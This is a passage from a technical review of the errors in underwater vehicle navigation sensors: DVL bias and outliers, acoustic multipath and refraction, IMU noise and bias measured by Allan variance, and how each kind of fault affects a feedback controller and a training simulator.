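A DVL must identify which part of the returning sound came from the seabed. If it mistakes an echo from a fish or a cloud of bubbles for the seabed's, it computes a velocity relative to that object, and the reading can be far from the vehicle's true velocity. *Unscented Kalman Filtering on Manifolds for AUV Navigation* (2022) shows outliers in DVL readings from a real mission at about 1.6 m/s, and gives reflected sound as one reason acoustic sensors are prone to them.

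Under ice, a Doppler velocity log (DVL) can track the wrong surface without malfunctioning. Claus, Kepper and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-loop one-way-travel-time navigation*, point out that an upward-facing DVL measures speed relative to ice that is drifting and rotating. If the ice moved at 0.1 m/s, an hour of dead reckoning would be wrong by 360 m. Most DVLs also report the distance to the seabed, and Fenton, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic methods for improved self-consistency of Doppler Velocity Log range-based bathymetry*, found that an uneven seabed biases these distances.

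Bias in the velocity has two common sources. One is misalignment, a small difference between the direction the DVL points and the direction the navigation software assumes. The other is an error in the value used for the speed of sound. The DVL calculates velocity by multiplying the frequency shift by the speed of sound, so a 0.5% error in the speed of sound causes a 0.5% error in the velocity. For a sound speed of 1,500 m/s, a 0.5% error is 7.5 m/s, roughly the effect of misjudging the water temperature by two degrees.

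The position error after an hour at 1.5 m/s would be

1.5 m/s × 3,600 s × 0.005 = 27 m.

A scale error stretches the whole computed track by the same factor, so a vehicle that turned round after half an hour and retraced its route would have an error of 13.5 m at the turning point and none at the end. Misalignment rotates the computed track, and the resulting position error also cancels out when the vehicle returns to the start. An operator who compares the computed position with GPS only when the vehicle surfaces near its launch point could overlook both faults.

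### A measured DVL error

Hegrenæs, Ramstad and colleagues measured DVL error in unusual detail in *Validation of a New Generation DVL for Underwater Vehicle Navigation*. In June 2016 they tested a new DVL made by Nortek on HUGIN, an AUV made by Kongsberg, in the Oslo fjord. All of them worked for one of the two companies. To find the vehicle's true track, they followed it with a ship that used precise GPS and an ultra-short-baseline system to record the vehicle's position about once a second. Software combined these positions with readings from the vehicle's inertial measurement unit (IMU) and a second DVL from another manufacturer. The software ran after the mission, so it could use later readings as well as earlier ones to estimate each position.

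Hegrenæs and colleagues divide the error into a static part, a slowly varying part and white noise. The static part includes misalignment and the scale error caused by a wrong speed of sound. They estimated the static part from about two and a half hours of driving at various speeds and altitudes, corrected for it, and tested the correction on a separate straight run. Over the whole mission, the slowly varying forward error had a root-mean-square of 1.1 mm/s, or about 0.06% of the average speed. On the straight run, dead reckoning over about 6 km ended with an error of 1.2 m, or 0.02% of the distance. The dead reckoning took the vehicle's orientation from the reference track, so it tested the DVL rather than the complete navigation system.

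These results come from a healthy, carefully calibrated instrument in easy conditions. The vehicle stayed 4–50 m above the seabed, well within the DVL's range of 180 m, and no other sonar was operating near the DVL's frequency. A simulator could reasonably use 0.06% as the lower end of the range for the slow error, but a wrong speed of sound could easily make the total ten times as large.

The white noise in the trial also changed with altitude and speed, whereas most simulators keep it fixed. Nortek's DVL estimates the noise level of each reading, so it can flag noisy readings, but this estimate does not cover bias. Hegrenæs and colleagues explain that a vehicle travelling in a straight line without outside position fixes cannot observe the slow errors of its DVL. The state estimator can then use biased velocities indefinitely without producing a suspicious innovation.

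Timing is a smaller source of error. A DVL reading is an average over the time the sound spends in the water, so it is slightly out of date. At 100 m above the seabed, the sound's round trip takes about 0.15 seconds.

### Reflected, bent and missing signals

An acoustic positioning system calculates distance from travel time, so the result is wrong if the sound does not take the expected path. Multipath is the arrival of sound by reflection from the surface or the seabed. If a vehicle and a beacon are both 100 m deep and 500 m apart, the path via the surface is 539 m long. If the direct signal is too weak and the receiver uses the reflection, the calculated distance is 39 m too long. The receiver can also use the reflection by mistake when both signals arrive. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) describes a receiver that calculates the likelihood of each possible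 distance, and shows that picking the most likely one produces outliers because reflections and interference create false peaks in the likelihood.

In *Robust Range-Only Beacon Localization*, Olson, Leonard and Teller studied distances that an Odyssey III AUV measured to four beacons off the coast of Italy in 2002. Some outliers came in bursts. Because the vehicle moves slowly and the conditions causing multipath also change slowly, several consecutive readings can follow the same reflected path. Their errors then vary smoothly as the vehicle moves, so the burst resembles valid data and a policy cannot remove it by smoothing its inputs.

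The rate of bad readings also changed during the mission. Olson and colleagues found little noise in the first 300 seconds, until the vehicle switched on its imaging sonar. The sonar could drown out a beacon's reply or trigger a false one. A vehicle can also mistake a beacon's reply to another vehicle for a reply to itself. *Raspi²USBL* (2025) also reports interference from thruster noise. In its lake test, most acoustic fixes were still within 5 m of the satellite position.

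The speed of sound in water changes with depth, so sound bends towards the slower water. Most navigation software ignores this ray bending and assumes a straight path. Kogucki and Papalia (2026), in *Characterizing Refraction-Induced Ranging Bias in Underwater Collaborative Localization*, simulated eleven floats that measured their distances to one another for a week in two Arctic regions, using reconstructed temperature and salinity data. The average error was small, −4.9 m in the Beaufort Sea and +4.0 m in the Fram Strait, but individual errors reached about 100 m in either direction. A measured distance can be too short because the simulation multiplied travel time by the speed of sound at the transmitter, which may be lower than the speed along the path.

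The bending of sound also creates shadow zones that no direct sound reaches. In the Fram Strait simulation, 29.5% of the attempts between the surface beacon and a float failed for this reason. The simulation excluded reflections and the absorption of sound by water, so this figure covers only the effect of shadow zones, not the total loss at sea. Because a shadow zone depends on the positions of the two devices and the water between them, an attempt is more likely to fail if the previous one did.

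Delay adds an error even when the signal takes a direct path. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 m/s moves 10 m while a signal goes to a beacon 5 km away and back. Systems with synchronized clocks need the signal to travel only one way, but Claus and colleagues calculate that a clock error of one millisecond changes the measured distance by 1.5 m.

### How often acoustic positioning fails

Engineers have treated outliers as a separate problem from noise since at least 1996, when Vaganay, Leonard and Bellingham published *Outlier rejection for autonomous acoustic navigation*. *Experimental evaluation of outliers filtering techniques in networked acoustic localisation systems* (Fenucci and Munafò, 2020) reports that the 1996 method discarded a measured distance when it differed too much from the predicted distance, given the uncertainty that the Kalman filter had calculated.

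Abrar and Harrison (2025), in *Robust Underwater Localization of Buoyancy Driven μFloats using Acoustic Time-of-Flight Measurements*, tested inexpensive acoustic modems in Puget Sound, Washington. Kaeli, Packard and colleagues (2019), in *A Range-Only Acoustic Localization Technique for Marine Robotics Applications*, tuned a simulator's fault rates by hand until its output resembled the distances they measured in their local waters. *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2023) reviews navigation by groups of vehicles and cites earlier work on lost acoustic messages. The table lists their figures alongside those from the other studies.

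| Source | Vehicle and place | Sample | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Odyssey III AUV, off Italy, 2002 | 25 distances, a typical set | Over 25% outliers | Measured |
| Fenucci and Munafò | ecoSUB AUV, Vobster Quay, England, April 2019 | One mission, two laps of a 50 m square | "Only a few" outliers | Measured |
| Abrar and Harrison | Buoy with GPS, Puget Sound, April 2025 | One deployment of about an hour | Position error: mean 139 m, median 18 m | Measured |
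| *Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* | Various | Earlier work | Up to 20–50% of messages lost | Cited |
| Kogucki and Papalia | Floats, Beaufort Sea and Fram Strait | 4,620 attempts in each region | 1.0% and 6.8% without a distance | Simulated |
| Kaeli and colleagues | AUV near a beacon | 5,000 simulated runs | 10% multipath, 10% false detections, 10% no reply | Tuned by hand |

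The measured outlier rates range from very low to more than a quarter, partly because conditions differed. The ecoSUB was close to its beacons in a flooded quarry, while the Odyssey III carried a sonar that interfered with its positioning. Fenucci and Munafò had so few real outliers that they tested their filters by replacing up to 10% of the distances with values 50–300% too long. They based these sizes on earlier field campaigns. If Kaeli and colleagues' three faults occur independently, at least one affects about 27% of attempts, which is close to the rate in Olson and colleagues' sample. Neither figure is a reliable average for AUVs in general.

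The position errors in Puget Sound had a heavy tail. If the errors in the two horizontal directions were independent Gaussians of equal size, the mean position error would be about 1.06 times the median. Abrar and Harrison's mean was almost eight times the median, because most signals arrive directly and give small errors, while a few are reflections or false detections and can be wrong by hundreds of metres. One false track in the data probably came from multipath between a single pair of buoys. Kaeli and colleagues point out that averaging over time works well against white noise but does not solve this problem.

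After Abrar and Harrison filtered out suspicious positions, the median error fell to 3.4 m and the mean to 12 m, but two errors of more than 250 m remained. They filtered the positions after the mission, using data from all the devices. A controller would have less information for rejecting a bad fix during a mission.

Acoustic errors can also change systematically over time. *STERN* (2023) reports that, in tests with a real ultra-short-baseline system, the first few fixes were typically noisier than the rest. The software estimated the starting velocity and heading from those fixes, and in one case their errors made the initialization fail. A simulator with a fixed noise level would not reproduce this extra noise at the start of an episode.

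### Limits of the field records

Operators publish few accounts of failures, and researchers often delete bad readings before they release or use a dataset. Lost vehicles leave an even larger gap. In the second Puget Sound deployment, Abrar and Harrison recovered only six of thirteen floats and lost the recordings on board the rest, though the losses may have had nothing to do with acoustics. Published data therefore come mainly from missions in which the vehicle returned.

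The other difficulty is that the true position and velocity are rarely known under water. Ohrem and colleagues fixed visual markers to the fish-farm net so that a camera could measure the distance independently. Fenucci and Munafò kept their vehicle on the surface, where it could receive GPS, and Abrar and Harrison used surface buoys in place of submerged floats. These methods provide a reference but avoid some conditions that cause faults, such as great depth and distance from the beacons.

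A missing reading or a jump of 200 m is visible in the data itself, but detecting a DVL bias of half a percent requires an accurate independent track. In the Oslo fjord, obtaining that track required a ship to follow the vehicle throughout the mission. Silent faults like this are therefore likely to be more common than published reports suggest.

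## Bench measurements of inertial sensors: white noise, bias and drift

Hegrenæs and colleagues needed a ship to measure the slow error of a Doppler velocity log (DVL). An inertial measurement unit (IMU) is much easier to test because it can sit on a table. While it stays still, the true rotation rate and specific force are constant, so any change in the readings is error. A typical test lasts about six hours, according to the US Air Force Academy course text *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*.

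### Splitting a stationary record

The usual tool for separating the errors in such a record is the Allan variance, which engineers first used to study clocks. Lethander and Taylor (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data*, cite two IEEE standards for it, 647-2006 and 952-2020. The Allan variance measures how much the average reading changes from one stretch of time to the next. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, gives the procedure:

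1. Divide the record into n consecutive bins of length τ.
2. Average the readings in each bin to get a₁, a₂, …, aₙ.
3. Compute σ²(τ) = Σ (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)² / (2(n − 1)), where the sum runs over all n − 1 neighbouring pairs.
4. Repeat for other values of τ and plot the square root, σ(τ), against τ with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The formula divides by 2 because the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of one average. Suppose four bins have averages of 1.2, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.1. The three differences are −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, their squares add up to 0.17, and σ is √(0.17/(2 × 3)), or about 0.17.

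On the plot, each kind of error produces a stretch with its own slope:

- A slope of −1/2 indicates white noise. Averaging for four times as long halves the error, so σ(τ) = N/√τ. The noise density N is the value of this line at τ = 1 second.
- A slope of 0 is the floor of the curve, called bias instability. Longer averaging no longer helps, because the bias itself wanders. Woodman attributes this to flicker noise in the electronics, which is strongest at low frequencies.
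- A slope of +1/2 indicates a random walk in the bias, with σ(τ) = K√(τ/3), where K is the size of the random walk. The longer the bins, the further the bias moves between them.

A steady linear drift gives a slope of +1. *Towards Navigation-Grade and Deployable Optomechanical Accelerometry* (2025) presents a measured curve with all four slopes. The accelerometer's noise density was 89.2 µg/√Hz, where 1 µg is a millionth of standard gravity. The curve's lowest point was 20.3 µg, at an averaging time of 579 seconds. White noise alone would have fallen to 3.7 µg at that averaging time, so most of the remaining error varied slowly.

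Woodman recorded an Xsens Mtx, a 30 g motion-capture sensor, for 12 hours. Its gyroscopes had noise densities of 0.075–0.079 °/s/√Hz, and their Allan deviations reached minimums of 32–43 °/h at averaging times between 270 and 620 seconds. In *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023), a one-hour gyroscope record shows white noise at averaging times up to about 250 seconds and a random walk at longer ones. Woodman recommends dividing a record into at least nine bins, which limits a one-hour record to averaging times of 400 seconds or less. Overlapping the bins, as in *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018), gives more pairs of averages to compare, but it can't replace a longer record.

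The floor of the Allan-deviation curve, which engineers often use as the measure of a sensor's drift, can be much smaller than the drift itself. Wheeler, Chamoun and colleagues (2022), in *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters*, calculate the curve for a gyroscope with white noise and Gauss-Markov drift whose correlation time is ten hours. The curve has a floor of 0.004 °/h, rises to a maximum of about 0.04 °/h, and falls again when the bins become much longer than the correlation time. By their formula, the drift's long-run standard deviation is 0.067 °/h, about 16 times the floor, so a simulator that used the floor as the size of the drift would make the drift far too small. Wheeler and colleagues recommend using the maximum, but with such a long correlation time that would require a record lasting days.

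In the standard inertial model, as *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) presents it, a measurement is the true value plus white noise and a bias that follows a random walk. According to *The Setting of IMU Parameters in Kalman Filtering-based Information Fusion* (2026), measured noise values tend to hold under different working conditions, whereas bias instability is harder to estimate. The random walk is an approximation because, as Woodman points out, a real bias stays within some range. A Gauss-Markov model fits that behaviour better but requires choosing a correlation time.

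### Errors that the test misses

A constant bias has no effect on the Allan plot because it cancels in every difference between neighbouring bins, as *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) notes. The plot therefore does not show turn-on bias, the offset present when a sensor is switched on, which can be much larger than the noise. *Parametric and State Estimation of Stationary MEMS-IMUs* (2023) reports a median gyroscope bias of 2.16 °/s across ten small Xsens DOT sensors, against noise of 0.033 °/s per reading. For the accelerometers, the bias was 0.181 m/s² and the noise 0.007 m/s².

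Manufacturers often give two figures for bias. In-run stability describes how much the bias wanders while the sensor is on, and repeatability describes how much it differs from one start to the next. Honeywell's *HGuide HG4930 MEMS Inertial Measurement Unit* lists a gyroscope stability of 0.25 °/h but a repeatability of 7 °/h. For a smaller model, Honeywell's *HG1125 HG1126 MEMS Micro Inertial Measurement Units* lists a stability of 20 °/h and a repeatability of 360 °/h. A simulator that used only the stability figure would understate the bias at the start of an episode by a factor of 18 to 28.

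Temperature changes also shift the bias, but bench tests usually keep the temperature steady. The control board of Blue Robotics' BlueROV2, a small underwater robot, has an IMU chip cheap enough for smartphones. According to the chip's datasheet, InvenSense's *ICM-20602* (2016), the gyroscope's bias changes by about 0.01 °/s, or 36 °/h, for each degree Celsius. If the chip cooled from 25 °C on deck to 5 °C in the water, the bias could shift by 720 °/h. Many IMUs contain a thermometer and correct for such shifts, but Woodman warns that the relationship between temperature and bias is often highly nonlinear.

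The ICM-20602 and the HG4930 are MEMS devices, which measure motion with microscopic moving parts. More expensive fibre-optic gyroscopes compare two beams of light that travel through a coil in opposite directions. Wheeler and colleagues trace drift in these gyroscopes to causes including uneven heating of the coil, the Earth's magnetic field and changes in laser power. The effects of uneven heating may fade within minutes, while those of changes in laser power may last for hours.

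Vibration can shift the average reading if the sensor responds slightly differently to motion in opposite directions. Honeywell's *HG4930 Performance and Environmental Information* gives a maximum gyroscope shift of 10–40 °/h, depending on the version, which is at least 40 times the in-run stability. The shift would not appear on a quiet bench but could appear on an underwater vehicle when the thrusters start. Impacts and restarts also change the bias, and *Learning IMU Bias with Diffusion Model* (2025) concludes that an exact formula for all these effects together is almost impossible.

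Scale and alignment errors mostly appear when the sensor moves. InvenSense gives a typical scale error of 1% for the gyroscope, so a 90° turn would produce a heading error of 0.9°.

A stationary test cannot show saturation. The ICM-20602 lets the user choose an accelerometer range between ±2 g and ±16 g, where g is standard gravity. Wider ranges have coarser resolution: the smallest step the sensor can report is about 0.06 mg (thousandths of g) in the narrowest range and 0.5 mg in the widest. If a collision produced 20 g for a hundredth of a second, the sensor would miss 4 g even in its widest range. The computed velocity would then be wrong by 0.39 m/s, adding 24 m of position error over the next minute. Drones are more likely to reach these limits than slow underwater vehicles.

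### A cheap unit and a navigation-grade unit

The table compares the ICM-20602 with a sensor that measures rotation with ring lasers, described in Honeywell's *HG9900 Inertial Measurement Unit*. Some values are converted to common units.

| Property | ICM-20602 | HG9900 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer white noise | 100 µg/√Hz | 1.3 µg/√Hz |
| Accelerometer bias | ±25 mg, or ±40 mg on a circuit board | 0.025 mg |
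| Gyroscope white noise | 0.24 °/√h | 0.0021 °/√h |
| Gyroscope bias | ±3,600 °/h | 0.0041 °/h |
| Accelerometer range | ±2 to ±16 g | ±20 g |
| Gyroscope range | ±250 to ±2,000 °/s | ±550 °/s |
| Size | 3 × 3 × 0.75 mm | 138 × 139 × 163 mm |

The HG9900's white noise is about a hundred times lower than the ICM-20602's, and its gyroscope bias is almost 900,000 times lower. The bias comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because InvenSense gives the initial offset, which a user can measure at rest and subtract, while Honeywell gives the variation between starts. Even after a perfect correction, however, one degree of warming would give the ICM-20602 a new gyroscope bias nearly 9,000 times the HG9900's.

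InvenSense's sensor specifications include white noise, initial offset and sensitivity to temperature, but not bias instability. A researcher who wants to simulate the sensor's drift would have to measure it or use a value from another sensor.

### How errors grow without correction

Suppose that a vehicle knows its position, velocity and orientation exactly, and then has to navigate by its IMU alone. This could happen when the DVL loses bottom lock. An accelerometer error e at time s changes the computed velocity from then on, so its effect on position grows with the time that remains. The total position error at time t is

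δp(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) e(s) ds.

For a constant accelerometer bias b, the integral gives

δp = b t² / 2.

White noise has no fixed value to integrate, but its standard deviation can be calculated. The errors at different times are independent, so their variances add up to N² ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)² ds = N² t³/3. The standard deviation of the position error is therefore

σₚ = N t^1.5 / √3.

A gyroscope bias w affects position through tilt. After t seconds, the computed orientation is wrong by an angle wt. The software then removes gravity in slightly the wrong direction and mistakes the remainder, about g w t, for horizontal acceleration. Using this as e(s) in the integral gives

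δp = g w t³ / 6,

with w in radians per second. Gyroscope white noise of density M makes the tilt a random walk, and the same method gives a standard deviation of g M t^2.5/√20.

For 60 seconds, the calculations are:

- accelerometer noise of 100 µg/√Hz: 0.000981 × 60^1.5 / √3 = 0.26 m
- accelerometer bias of 1 mg: 0.00981 × 60² / 2 = 17.7 m
- gyroscope bias of 10 °/h: 9.81 × 0.0000485 × 60³ / 6 = 17 m

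The next table adds the ICM-20602's gyroscope noise and two other durations. A 30 m trench might interrupt the DVL for about twenty seconds.

| Error source | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer noise, 100 µg/√Hz | 0.05 m | 0.26 m | 8 m |
| Gyroscope noise, 0.004 °/s/√Hz | 0.27 m | 4.3 m | 1,350 m |
| Accelerometer bias, 1 mg | 2.0 m | 17.7 m | 1,770 m |
| Gyroscope bias, 10 °/h | 0.63 m | 17 m | 17,100 m |

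If the four errors are independent and these are their typical sizes, they combine to about 25 m after 60 seconds. A simulator that includes only accelerometer noise produces about 1% of that error. Adding gyroscope noise raises the simulated error to 4.3 m, about a sixth of the total. The biases in the table are modest for a cheap sensor. An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 40 mg would cause an error of about 700 m in a minute.

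The difference between white noise and bias is hard to see in individual readings. To simulate white noise at time steps of Δt, an engineer must convert its density N to a standard deviation per reading, σ = N/√Δt. At 50 readings a second, 100 µg/√Hz becomes 0.7 mg. Using 0.1 mg per reading, without the conversion, would make the noise seven times too small. The correct 0.7 mg is close to the bias of 1 mg, but after a minute the bias has caused 67 times as much position error as the noise.

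Bias also causes far more error than noise in the better unit, the HG9900. Over 60 seconds, its accelerometer bias produces a position error of 0.44 m, compared with 0.04 m from gyroscope noise and less than 0.01 m from accelerometer noise.

These formulas hold for several minutes. Over longer times, horizontal errors oscillate with a period of 84.4 minutes, the Schuler period, as USAFA explains. A tilt error causes a false acceleration, which moves the computed position. Because the Earth is round, the software then changes its estimate of which way is down, which counteracts the tilt error. The formulas also describe navigation without feedback, so they don't include the effect of a controller that steers by the wrong estimate.

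### Real drift and simulated drift

Woodman tested the effect of these errors by running a navigation program on 500 one-minute recordings from the stationary Mtx. The computed position drifted by 153 m on average. Only 1.8 m of that was vertical, as expected if tilt was the cause. Replacing the accelerometer readings with perfect values made almost no difference. In these recordings, accelerometer noise was the main cause of drift for only the first 0.3 seconds, after which gyroscope errors dominated.

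Woodman then simulated the same sensor with the noise and bias instability from his Allan plots, and found that white noise in the gyroscopes caused most of the drift. This seems to contradict the calculations above, but the simulation assumed that the initial biases were known exactly, and the Mtx's gyroscopes were about 19 times as noisy as the ICM-20602's. With that much noise, the formula gives a mean horizontal error of about 100 m after a minute. The real sensor drifted significantly faster than the simulated one. Woodman calculated that an initial gyroscope bias of 0.03 °/s, which an Allan plot would not have shown, would account for the difference.

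In *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism*, Grimaldi, Di Maria and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Stonefish, an underwater simulator. They compared its simulated IMU with more than nine hours of data from a real one, a JIMS-80. White noise dominated the simulator's old IMU model, which lacked the real sensor's slow bias drift. The new model adds a random-walk bias, Gauss-Markov noise, scale and alignment errors, temperature effects, vibration and a limited range. Its Allan curves resemble those of the real sensor.

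That match shows that the equations can reproduce the stationary behaviour of one IMU. Grimaldi and colleagues describe the parameter values as illustrative, so users still need values for their own sensors. The stationary data also could not test the vibration model, which adds a small sine wave to the readings. A sine wave averages to zero, so it would not reproduce the constant shift that Honeywell specifies for vibration.

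### Where normal bias ends and a fault begins

Defining a sensor fault requires a specification of what is normal for that sensor, as well as its readings. A gyroscope bias of 10 °/h would be normal for an ICM-20602, which could produce it after warming by less than a third of a degree. It would also be normal for an HG4930, whose bias varies between starts with a standard deviation of 7 °/h. In an HG9900, the same bias would be more than 2,000 times the specified repeatability and would clearly indicate a fault.

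Even a specification does not sharply separate healthy sensors from faulty ones. If the HG4930's bias follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 7 °/h, about a third of healthy starts exceed 7 °/h in either direction. A limit of three standard deviations, or 21 °/h, would wrongly flag only about one healthy start in 370, but it would miss any fault that added less than that. InvenSense states that its bias figures come from tests of sample parts and are not guaranteed in production.

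The mission can set a different limit. Aircraft gyroscopes are usually required to drift by less than 0.01 °/h, and Wheeler and colleagues explain this by the position error that drift causes. An aircraft flying level around the Earth must tip its nose down by one degree every 60 nautical miles, so for the position error to grow by less than one nautical mile per hour, the gyroscope's angle error must grow by less than a sixtieth of a degree per hour. They also calculate that the limit can be looser if the drift has a short correlation time, because more of it cancels out.

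If an underwater vehicle's position error must stay below 5 m during a one-minute DVL outage, the largest acceptable biases, each considered alone, are 0.28 mg for the accelerometer and 2.9 °/h for the gyroscope. An HG4930 with typical biases of 1.7 mg and 7 °/h would exceed both limits even when it meets its specification. A training simulator therefore needs some bias in every episode, including those that represent healthy sensors, and a larger or suddenly changing bias in episodes that represent a fault.

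## What theory says each fault does to a feedback controller

The position errors calculated for inertial sensors grew because nothing corrected them. A feedback controller moves the vehicle in response to each reading, which changes the next reading. This loop suppresses some sensor errors and turns others into real movement, as a one-equation model can show.

### A vehicle holding position

Suppose a vehicle tries to stay at position 0 on a line. At each step, a sensor measures its position x with an error e, and the controller moves the vehicle in the opposite direction by a fraction g of the reading:

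x(k+1) = x(k) − g y(k), where y(k) = x(k) + e(k).

With g = 0.1, this becomes x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) − 0.1 e(k). Without sensor error, the vehicle covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step.

White noise of standard deviation s makes the position scatter. Each new error is independent of the current position, so the variance P of the position follows

P(k+1) = (1 − g)² P(k) + g² s².

Once the variance settles, P(k+1) equals P(k), and solving for P gives a standard deviation of s√(g/(2 − g)), or about 0.23s at g = 0.1. The vehicle moves much less than its readings scatter because successive errors partly cancel. A smaller g reduces the movement further, to 0.10s at g = 0.02.

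A sensor bias b makes the controller drive the vehicle to −b and hold it there, because the sensor reads zero at that position. The vehicle covers 95% of the distance in 29 steps. The final position does not depend on the gain g, so lowering the gain, which helps against white noise, only delays the error. Once the vehicle has settled, its readings look the same as they would under perfect control.

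If the error drifts by r per step, the position settles to x(k) = −r k + r/g. The vehicle follows the drift in the opposite direction, lagging it by r/g, or ten steps' worth of drift, and the reading stays at r/g. With a drift of 1 cm per step, the reading stays at 10 cm while the vehicle moves away by 1 cm every step.

One outlier of size A moves the vehicle by 0.1 A. The following readings are correct, so the displacement shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below a tenth of its initial size after 22 steps.

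If the reading freezes at a value c, the vehicle moves by −0.1 c at every step. Because its movement no longer changes the reading, the vehicle continues at constant speed indefinitely. This can happen even if the vehicle starts near its target, because the frozen value can come from ordinary noise. With one step per second, a reading stuck at 0.5 m would move the vehicle 3 m in a minute and 180 m in an hour. If the reading froze at exactly zero, the controller would do nothing, and any current would carry the vehicle away.

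The table applies these results to a vehicle that starts at 0.

| Error in the reading | Example | Position after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | s = 0.5 m | Scatter of 0.11 m around 0 |
| Bias | 0.5 m | −0.50 m |
| Drift | 0.01 m per step | −0.50 m |
| Outlier | 5 m, at the first step only | −0.001 m, after −0.50 m at first |
| Freeze | 0.5 m | −3.0 m |

A scale error does little harm in this task. If the sensor reports 1.2 x, the effect is the same as raising g from 0.1 to 0.12, and the vehicle still settles at 0. With a delay of up to 15 steps, the vehicle oscillates but eventually settles, while at 16 steps the oscillations grow.

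Many controllers also use integral action, which adds up past readings and adjusts the command until their average is zero. Engineers include it to counter steady disturbances such as a current, which would otherwise hold this vehicle away from its target. It does not protect against sensor faults. The vehicle still settles at −b under a bias, and it follows the error without the lag under a drift. The sum keeps growing during a freeze at a nonzero value, so the position error increases with the square of time instead of at a constant rate.

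### Equal variance, different correlation

Training with more white noise does not prepare a controller for a sensor bias. Suppose one simulator draws a new error at every step from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, while another draws one error from the same distribution at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Across many episodes, the errors at any single step have the same distribution in both simulators, but the vehicle's position error is 0.23 times s in the first and s in the second.

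The simulators differ only in how the errors at different steps are correlated. Gauss-Markov noise covers the range between them if the simulator scales the random part so that the variance stays the same:

e(k+1) = φ e(k) + √(1 − φ²) w(k).

Here w has standard deviation s, and so does e for any φ between 0 and 1. Grimaldi and colleagues use this form for the correlated noise in their simulated inertial measurement unit (IMU). In the position-holding example, the standard deviation of the position is then

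s √[ g/(2 − g) × (1 + (1 − g)φ) / (1 − (1 − g)φ) ].

| Correlation φ between successive errors | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error, as a multiple of s | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

White noise would need a standard deviation of 4.4 times s to produce the same position error as a bias of typical size s. A policy trained on noise that large would probably learn to react weakly to every reading. It would then correct real displacements slowly, and the bias would still eventually move the vehicle by the full amount.

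Grimaldi and colleagues made a similar comparison for dead reckoning, using two models of a Doppler velocity log (DVL) that both had short-term noise of about 0.02 m/s. Over three simulated hours at rest, position error grew by 0.21 m per hour with white noise and by 0.56 m per hour with a random-walk bias. The ratio depends on the chosen size of the bias. It can also depend on the simulator's time step, because their DVL formula multiplies each random change in bias by Δt, whereas their IMU formula uses √Δt. Halving the time step would reduce the DVL's bias drift by about 30% unless the user adjusts the size of the changes.

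Correlation also determines how much a policy can gain by averaging. Averaging n readings divides white noise by √n but leaves a bias unchanged, because every reading contains the same bias. With a bias of 0.1 m and white noise of 0.4 m, averaging 16 readings reduces the noise to 0.1 m and averaging 1,600 reduces it to 0.01 m, but the bias stays at 0.1 m. Averaging reduces drift, but less than it reduces white noise. If Gauss-Markov errors have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, averaging a hundred of them reduces the error only as much as averaging about six independent ones.

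### When memory can remove a bias

A policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network or one that receives its last fifty observations, can do more than average its readings. It can also learn how they normally respond to its commands and look for deviations. This can reveal a bias only if the bias is observable, meaning that different bias values would produce different readings.

In the position-holding example, the controller cannot detect a constant sensor bias, however much it remembers. A vehicle at 0 with a bias of 0.5 m produces the same reading as a healthy vehicle at 0.5 m. The controller sends both the same command, they move by the same amount, and their next readings are again identical. A sensor drift of r per step also cannot be distinguished from a current that pushes the vehicle by r per step, since in both cases the readings follow y(k+1) = 0.9 y(k) + r. The vehicle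 in the current comes to rest 10r from its target, while the one with the faulty sensor keeps moving away.

Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026), in *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, encounter this problem in a controller that plans ahead using recorded data. Their method estimates a constant offset in each output, but it requires that the controlled system have no "integrating modes", quantities that keep their value when no command acts on them, such as position in still water. The method also aims to bring the measured output to its target, so if the offset is a sensor bias, the vehicle ends up in the wrong place even when the measured output matches the target exactly.

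Pannocchia and Rawlings published a test for such cases, which *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) reproduces. For a single quantity with x(k+1) = a x(k) + command and y = x + b, the test uses the matrix

| | x | b |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x without a command | a − 1 | 0 |
| Reading | 1 | 1 |

Both x and b are observable if the matrix has rank 2, meaning that neither row is a multiple of the other. For position, a = 1 and the first row contains only zeros, so the rank is less than 2. The rank is 2 for a = 0.9, which describes a quantity that returns to zero by itself. The pitch of many underwater vehicles behaves like this because their buoyancy acts above their centre of mass. If such a vehicle normally floats level and has come to rest with its thrusters off, but the sensor still reads 3°, the sensor probably has a bias of 3°.

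A second position sensor without a bias would add the row (1, 0) and make the first sensor's bias observable. If the second sensor has an unknown bias of its own, an estimator can recover only the difference between the two biases. Heinze Faro and colleagues state that, in general, an estimator can identify at most as many constant disturbances as there are measured outputs. An estimator with one speed sensor therefore can't identify both the sensor's bias and an unknown current.

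On an actual vehicle, which errors the readings can determine depends on how the vehicle moves. Klein and Diamant (2015), in *Observability Analysis of DVL/PS Aided INS for a Maneuvering AUV*, studied an inertial navigation system that receives velocities from a DVL. Apart from position errors, which velocity readings cannot reveal, the system can have the same twelve errors that Cohen and Klein's filter tracks, in velocity, orientation, accelerometer bias and gyroscope bias. They calculated how many independent combinations of these errors the readings determine.

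| Motion | Observable combinations, out of 12 | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 8 | Heading error, vertical gyroscope bias, and two mixtures of tilt and accelerometer bias |
| Turning on the spot at 1° per second | 10 | Heading error and vertical gyroscope bias |
| Travelling at 10 m/s while turning at 1° per second | 11 | One mixture that includes the heading error |

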